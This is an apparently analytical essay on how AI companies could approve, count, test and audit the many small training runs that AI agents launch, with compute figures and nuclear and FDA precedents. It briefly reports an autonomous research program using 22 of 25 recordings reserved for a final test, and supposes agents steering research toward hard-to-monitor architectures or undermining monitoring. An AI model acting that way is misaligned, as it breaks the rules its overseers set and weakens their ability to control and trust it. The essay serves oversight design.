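The five-minute ablation needs no human decision, because the tiny model can't do anything dangerous and the company can repeat the experiment if something goes wrong. The agent that launches it could do harm, since it may be a frontier model with permission to run any command. The company should limit and monitor what the agent can do. Having a person approve each ablation wouldn't address this risk, because that person would be reviewing the tiny model instead of the agent.

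A person needs to decide whether to approve the short RL run on the strongest internal model before it starts. The example with 16,000 attempts would take at least 2.8 hours on 64 chips, and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop its September run after a person began to look at the alert. A company that relied on stopping bad runs might therefore stop one only when it was nearly finished. The approver should examine the tasks, the scoring and the sandbox. A person also needs to decide whether to approve the new checkpoint before anyone uses it, because approving the run doesn't establish that the resulting model is safe.

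The fine-tune of the monitor can go ahead without approval as long as the old monitor stays in place, but a person should decide whether to replace it. Suppose the old monitor catches 180 of 200 known failures and raises 100,000 alerts a week, while the new one catches 176 and raises 50,000. Each detection rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the test can't show whether the new monitor is really worse at catching failures. Fewer alerts might improve safety overall, since people can read a larger share of them. The agents that the monitor watches should not supply its training examples or choose the test.

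A rule that covers only training runs would miss the decision to change the main recipe. A slightly better learning-rate schedule may need only the usual tests, while a new reward or data filter could change how every later model behaves. The company can reverse a code edit in a minute before the next large run, but afterwards it may have to repeat a $70 million run to remove the effect. A person therefore needs to approve the change before the large run begins, or before the company applies it to a model already in use.

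### Few reserved decisions or many?

The main argument for a short list is that people's attention is limited. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a week, agents make 2,000 requests, and ten requests contain a serious flaw. Suppose also that the chance of noticing a flaw in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30), so a reviewer has a 63% chance after half an hour. The company could review different numbers of requests, choosing those that look most dangerous:

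| Requests reviewed | Time for each | Flawed requests among them | Flaws caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 4 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 8 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 10 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, reviewing 200 requests works best. Reviewing everything works worst, even before accounting for people's tendency to approve what an agent proposes. But the result depends on how the company chooses the 200. A random selection would contain only one flawed request on average, and reviewers would catch about 0.6 flaws a week, fewer than with a quick look at everything.

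Reserving few decisions for humans also leaves more room for useful research. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views in *Iron Makes Iron*, wants people to keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to enforce it. But he worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead policymakers to treat all use of AI to improve AI as suspect and ignore the downsides of their policies. OpenAI's November survey suggests that a rule that slowed agents severely would be unpopular with researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months, though the survey measured the value of agents and not the burden of approvals.

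One argument for reserving many decisions for humans is that agents could do harm even if humans made every decision on a short list. Pistillo and colleagues describe an agent that steers research towards architectures that are hard to monitor, or approves safety experiments that waste resources. Each experiment could be small, cheap and harmless on its own. People who approved only large runs and deployments might notice the change only after it had shaped the next model.

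Companies will also be under growing pressure to shorten their list of decisions reserved for humans. If a project takes 90 hours of research and 10 hours of human decisions, removing the decisions saves 10% of the time. If agents make the research ten times faster, it takes nine hours and the decisions still take ten, so removing them saves more than half the time. A company that starts with many reserved decisions can give up some and still keep the important ones, but a long list of trivial approvals could also make people less willing to defend any of them.

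The choice depends largely on how well a company can identify dangerous runs in advance. The known incidents of 2026 support a fairly short list, because many of them involved capable models with tools. But that evidence is biased, because OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the same kinds of work and so was less likely to discover a problem in a small experiment elsewhere. Unclassified kinds of run should therefore go to a person by default, at least until the company has tested what they can do.

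## How can many runs be approved and counted together?

A company that decides on some kinds of run individually still has to control the others. It can approve those in groups and track what they use and achieve. Four methods for doing this are batch approval, running totals, adoption decisions and capability tests at set intervals. These methods detect different gains.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 2,000 runs in 30 days:

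- 1,900 are ablations that start from random weights and use 10²¹ FLOP each. The company adopts 100 of the changes, each worth 1%, which gives the multiplier of 2.7 calculated earlier.
- 60 are short RL runs on a strong internal model, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous one saved. Each uses 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and multiplies the model's effective compute by 1.025, so the whole chain multiplies it by 4.4.
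- 40 are fine-tunes of a small model on text that the strong model wrote, at 10¹⁹ FLOP each.

Together, the runs use about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL chain uses less than 1% of that but multiplies a model's effective compute by more than the recipe changes do.

### Batch approval

In batch approval, one human decision permits a set of runs within stated limits:

1. The team writes a request that names the purpose, the starting checkpoints, the tools and network access, the compute per run and in total, and an end date.
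2. A person approves, changes or rejects the request.
3. Engineers turn the limits into settings in the job scheduler, which refuses any run outside them. The agent can then ask for a separate decision on that run.
4. On the end date the permission expires. The team reports what the runs used and produced, and has to make a new request if it wants to continue.

The example needs three requests, one for each kind of run. If a reviewer spends ten hours on each request, the reviews take 30 hours and cost $4,500 at $150 an hour. Reviewing every run separately for half an hour would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000.

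A scheduler can check a FLOP limit or an end date but not a purpose, so part of the approval may not be enforced by any software. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes this problem in his own small music project. He gave an autonomous research program an objective and written rules, and let it choose its experiments. One rule reserved 25 recordings for a final test. The recordings were labeled as reserved, but no software blocked access to them. The program used 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. This is one developer's experience, but a company would have the same weakness if it approved a batch in words and left the agents to interpret them.

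The limit on starting checkpoints needs especially careful wording, because only the first run's starting checkpoint exists when the person approves the RL batch. If the approval covers that checkpoint alone, the second run has to wait for a new decision. If it covers the checkpoint "and its descendants", all 60 runs can go ahead. The company could also allow, say, ten generations before somebody has to review the batch again.

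Batch approval limits the resources runs use, so it does little to stop agents from improving the training recipe. The agents can collect 100 improvements while all 1,900 ablations stay within their limits.

### Running totals

A running total shows how much compute runs have used across several batches. The company records each run's project, compute, starting checkpoint and any models that generated its training data. When a total reaches a limit, the next run waits for a person to approve it.

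A total for each project shows when a team splits up a large job or keeps renewing a batch. As in the earlier recipe example, the total doesn't measure progress.

A total per model ancestry adds a model's compute to that of every model it descends from, and it must count each ancestor only once. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tunes two copies and merges them, adding the full histories of both copies would count the original run twice. That alone would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

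Compute is a poor measure of the RL chain, since all 60 runs together add only 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.04% of the original's compute if the original took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting generations works better, because a rule that stops every line for human review after 20 successive runs would have a person review the chain three times, however much compute the runs used.

A company can leave the teacher's compute out of a distilled model's total and record the teacher's name separately, so that a reviewer can see where the model's ability came from. If distilled models inherited all of their teacher's counted compute, almost every model would soon reach the limit.

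Such records have to cover data and code as well as weights. After Meiklejohn abandoned two lines of work and removed them from his project folder, 1,120 generated files remained in shared storage. A later line of research loaded 131 of them to calculate a cutoff. Those files barely changed the result, but the program had not recorded where every file came from.

Even a complete ancestry record can omit the gain from an improved training recipe. The company's next pretraining run starts from random weights, so it has no ancestors, and the earlier experiments affect it only through the code and data.

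### Adoption decisions

An adoption decision covers that route. Before results enter the main recipe, a person decides whether to take them:

1. The team freezes a list of proposed changes, so that agents can't add more during the review.
2. It repeats the most important experiments with new random seeds.
3. It trains models with the old recipe and with all the changes together, at several sizes.
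4. A person examines the combined gain and any side effects, then accepts the set, removes some changes or rejects it.
5. The company records the gain since the last recipe that had a full review.

A person should decide on the changes as a set. In 100 separate decisions, each change gains only 1%, so none looks important. Comparing the recipe with all 100 changes to the original shows a 2.7-fold gain, or 1.95-fold if the changes overlap as much as those Gundlach and colleagues measured. Training both recipes with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP takes 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about 12% of what the programme used.

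These comparisons mostly measure the loss, which is a poor measure of side effects. A new data filter might lower the loss but also remove the examples from which a model learns to admit mistakes. The approver may also depend on agents to summarize the evidence.

A narrow definition of the main recipe leaves another gap, because employees could start using the stronger model produced by the RL chain without changing the recipe. An adoption decision covers this gain only if it also applies when a team starts using a checkpoint.

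### Capability tests at set intervals

Interval tests measure the models themselves:

1. The company chooses a baseline, such as the last fully assessed model, and a fixed set of tests.
2. It sets an interval in days, runs or compute, and tests whenever the first of these limits is reached.
3. It tests the latest checkpoint in every active line with the same tools and the same time to think as the baseline had.
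4. If the gain reaches an action level, the line stops until a person has decided what to do.

The action level has to be lower than the gain the company wants to stay below, because models improve between tests:

action level = limit ÷ largest gain expected in one interval

Suppose the limit for the RL chain is a fourfold gain in effective compute, and the company tests after every ten runs. Ten runs multiply effective compute by 1.28, so the action level is 4 / 1.28, or about 3.1. The chain continues after run 40, when the measured gain is 2.7, but stops after run 50, when it is 3.4. If the action level had been set at the limit itself, the chain would have continued until the test after run 60, when the gain would have been 4.4.

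Real test scores are less precise. With 200 tasks, of which a model solves about half, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the score rises by 2 points every ten runs, and the model is tested at that interval, the change between consecutive tests is too small to detect. The total gain over the fixed baseline reaches 12 points after 60 runs, which is just large enough to detect. With 800 tasks, the margin falls to about 5 points, so the gain would be detectable after 30 runs, when it reaches 6 points.

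Interval tests can't detect the recipe gain directly, because the ablations produce only weak models that the company deletes. The company can measure the gain by training a reference model of fixed size with the current recipe, for example once a month. On the earlier loss curve, a run of 10²² FLOP ends at a loss of 2.26 with the old recipe and 2.18 with all 100 changes, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Each reference run adds about 0.5% to the programme's compute.

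In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a report from the research centre GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar measurement for whole companies, tracking how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. They warn that this figure doesn't reveal the cause of a gain or the best score a company can reach.

The table shows what each instrument would catch in the example.

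| Instrument | 100 recipe changes | Chain of 60 RL runs | 40 distillation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch approval | Misses the gain | Stops the chain if the approval limits the generations | Shows the teacher if the request has to name it |
| Running totals | Count the compute but not the gain | Catch it by generations, not by compute | Show the teacher if the record includes data |
| Adoption decision | Catches the gain if someone tests the changes together | Catches it if the rule covers checkpoints in use | Catches it on the same condition |
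| Interval tests | Catch it through a reference model | Catch it if the tests are precise enough | Catch it if the company tests the small model |

### Inspecting a sample of completed runs

These instruments rely on summaries, limits and scores. To check whether individual runs were what their records claimed, people can inspect some of them afterwards. If they inspect a randomly chosen fraction p of the runs, and k runs are bad, the chance that they see at least one bad run is:

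1 − (1 − p)^k

Inspecting 1% of the 2,000 runs means reading 20 of them, which takes about ten hours. The chance of catching at least one bad run is about 10% if ten of the runs are bad and 63% if a hundred are. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of catching any given bad run falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 8% with ten bad runs and 55% with a hundred.

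A small sample is therefore useful for finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. If the programme contains ten bad runs, people would need to inspect about 21% of it, or 411 runs, to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Even if 20 inspected runs are all fine, up to about 14% of the programme, or some 280 runs, could still be bad at the usual 95% confidence level.

The company can do better by dividing the runs according to risk. In the example, it could inspect all 100 RL and distillation runs and a random 1% of the ablations. That takes about 60 hours, and a bad RL run can go undetected only if the inspector misreads it. The random sample is still necessary because the company may be wrong about which runs are risky. Agents should not know in advance which runs people will inspect.

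Chan and colleagues suggest that a company record, for each sampled output, whether a person had already reviewed it, what defects inspectors found and when, and how serious they were. If runs that passed review contain as many defects as runs nobody reviewed, the review isn't working. What counts as a defect is fairly clear for code but much harder to agree on for a conclusion drawn from an experiment.

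Inspecting a run afterward can't undo a leak or a break-in, but it is usually enough to deal with a mistaken ablation, provided it happens before anyone decides whether to adopt the result.

### Precedents: nuclear plants and medical devices

Operators of US nuclear plants make too many small changes to ask the regulator about each one. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on "changes, tests, and experiments", an operator may make a change without prior approval unless it affects the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meets any of eight criteria.

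Four of the criteria apply to changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents and equipment malfunctions already covered by the plant's safety analysis. Others cover a new type of accident, a malfunction with a different result, and changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last covers departures from the safety analysis's methods of calculation, so an operator can't make a change look harmless by switching to a more favourable method. An AI company would need a similar rule for changes to its capability tests.

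The operator writes down why a change needs no approval, keeps the record, and sends the regulator a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. So the operator decides which changes need approval, but inspectors can check its reasoning later.

Cumulative change is a known difficulty with this rule. The operator compares each change with the safety analysis as updated, including the changes made since the last formal update, so the baseline moves forward. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, limits the drift for radiation doses, and the regulator has endorsed it. One change may use up at most 10% of the gap between the currently calculated dose and the regulatory limit. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the remaining share of the gap is:

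0.9ⁿ

Ten such changes leave 35% of the original gap, and 20 leave 12%. The steps shrink as the plant approaches the limit and never add up to the whole gap. The guidance also sets a fixed ceiling, which may be lower than the limit, for each kind of accident.

An AI company could treat a capability threshold in the same way. If a model scores 40 on a test and the threshold is 80, the next unreviewed update would be allowed to add at most 4 points, the one after that 3.6, and so on. This would work for the RL chain even with a moving baseline. But nobody can calculate a model's hacking ability before a training run as confidently as engineers can calculate a radiation dose, using accepted methods, before they change the plant.

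The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to AI medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it the power to authorise such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the intended modifications, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. An updated model that fails the agreed tests can't go into use under the plan.

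This combines batch approval with an adoption rule, and it addresses cumulative change more explicitly than the nuclear rule does. The guidance recommends that, for each modification, manufacturers compare the modified device with the unmodified one. It also recommends that they explain how the modifications affect one another and describe their collective impact. The baseline also stays fixed when another manufacturer wants to show that its product is equivalent to an approved device. That manufacturer must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made later under the plan.

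The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications. This limit makes the collective assessment possible. If a manufacturer can include or leave out each modification, five modifications give 32 combinations, while 100 give about 10³⁰. An AI company also can't describe 100 changes in advance, because its agents have yet to find them. It could commit in advance to the tests that any combination must pass, but that is closer to an adoption decision than to a change control plan.

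In both precedents, an outside regulator sets the terms and can penalise a company that sorts its changes dishonestly. A company that uses batch approval on its own has no such check unless it allows an outsider to provide one.

### Caps on research compute

Governments could also limit experiments without sorting them, by restricting the compute that companies use for research. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is the best-known recent plan for slowing AI down and comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. It describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would do this through slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor,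 describes joint regulation with China as essential to the plan.

Under Plan A, the participating countries limit the growth of their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year, according to a passage quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. This restricts experiments only indirectly, because a company can still choose to use more of its chips for research. For the research itself, the plan relies heavily on openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a regime in which roughly everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Countries could then object to a line of research before it produced a large model.

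AI Futures Project gave figures for research compute in *How to pace the US frontier*, a follow-up about domestic regulation that it calls tentative. In the main example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and the agents that run them. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check how it divides its compute.

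Such a cap covers every run, however small, so a company gains nothing by splitting up a job. But at a large company with 100,000 chips, 5% of compute is still 5,000 chips. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, those chips could finish all 2,000 runs in the example in about 11 days if the agents themselves used none of that compute. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same chips more than nine months. Companies under the cap might therefore rely even more on small experiments, and faster training code would let them fit more experiments into the same share.

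One objection to a cap on research is that it also slows safety research. Some safety experiments need a lot of compute, and so does good monitoring. If monitoring counts towards the cap, a company can free up compute for experiments by monitoring less.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, takes this objection seriously. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of the full plan, carried out well; 50% after a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research; and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and an author might be expected to rate the plan highly, but the estimate for harsh caps is still well above the one for no slowdown.

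The 25% minimum in the follow-up is meant to protect safety work. Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research because many projects serve both, so AI Futures Project proposes that regulators check only whether the company publishes the work. A company that used compute counted toward the minimum to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, a company may keep its best code out of research it has to publish, which would make the safety results less relevant to its real models. The group suggests starting at 5% and raising the minimum once the arrangement seems to work.

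The group also concedes that a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while models are fairly weak, although it thinks a slowdown matters most when they are strong. It would prefer to limit each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, if regulators could run such a system well.

Other proposals combine a cap with more selective rules. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends layers of restrictions on companies' internal research compute, beginning with a hard cap on the total. IFP, an American think tank, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. This would be better for safety work than a uniform cap, but somebody would have to classify the activities, a task AI Futures Project wants to spare regulators.

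### Finding runs that nobody registered

Every method described so far assumes that the company knows about all its runs. A run missing from the register won't be included in any batch, total or sample.

Clymer and colleagues addressed this in their recommendation on compute misuse, which covers experiments and inference as well as training runs. They suggest tools such as monitoring, compute limits on experiments and internal security. These tools have to work even if a model tries to undermine them, unless the developer has strong evidence that it can trust the model. A developer that detects suspicious activity should restrict the agents' access and, if necessary, shut them down.

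They want this in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. They define that as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The definition is easy to understand but hard to measure, because no company is going to do either as a test. They say their thresholds are meant to help people communicate, not to trigger action.

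One practical check is to compare the computing measured by the chips' own meters with an independent record, the register, which shows how much the approved runs should have used. A day on 100,000 chips is 2.4 million chip-hours, so a 1% difference between the records would leave 24,000 chip-hours unexplained. That is enough for 34 runs of 10²¹ FLOP, or more than 3,000 fine-tunes as small as the one in *s1*. The comparison could reveal a large unauthorised run but would probably miss a small one, which fits the recommendation's emphasis on "egregious" misuse.

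It is safer to require small runs to be registered before they can start. If chips accept only jobs with a valid permit, there will be fewer unregistered runs to detect afterwards. Comparing the two records is then a way to check that the permit system works, and different people should maintain each record.

### What would outsiders be able to see?

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and what access the agents have to training runs and evaluations. A company that uses batch approval already has much of this information. In the example, it could report that three approvals let agents allocate 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days. Pistillo and colleagues also want a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force to turn such measures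 into a common standard.

GovAI's metrics would also record how people reached their decisions. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey for high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run. Staff would state whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could include the survey in its sign-off procedure for training runs.

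Batch approval would make the survey practical for small runs too, because staff would fill it in for three requests and one adoption decision instead of 2,000 runs. But staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputation, or may not notice its influence, as seemed to happen with many of the 61 analysts in the earlier trial. The answers also don't show whether the decisions were good.

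Two more of the GovAI metrics are directly relevant to small runs. A permission list would show which actions agents may take, including starting training runs, and what human review each action needs. Practice may differ from the list if exceptions are easy to get. A breakdown of compute would separate pretraining, experiments, internal use of models and serving customers. Chan and colleagues think companies already track compute closely, and suggest software could label the jobs. They consider the breakdown commercially sensitive, so they recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

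Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and outsiders would struggle to verify it. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's review of Anthropic the most extensive independent assessment so far, but report that a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped midway. Auditors would need that figure to enforce a 25% minimum for safety research.

The law requires some reporting, but not a register of runs. Under California's *SB 53*, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports on assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn things that outside researchers can't. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to have frontier AI frameworks that could include such information. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing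 and proposed rules mostly don't require specific information about the work and decisions that companies delegate to agents.

California may go further. On 16 November 2026, its Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's voluntary figures on automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Those figures describe the share of work that AI leads, so a company could report 26% whether its agents had started 2,000 training runs or 200,000.
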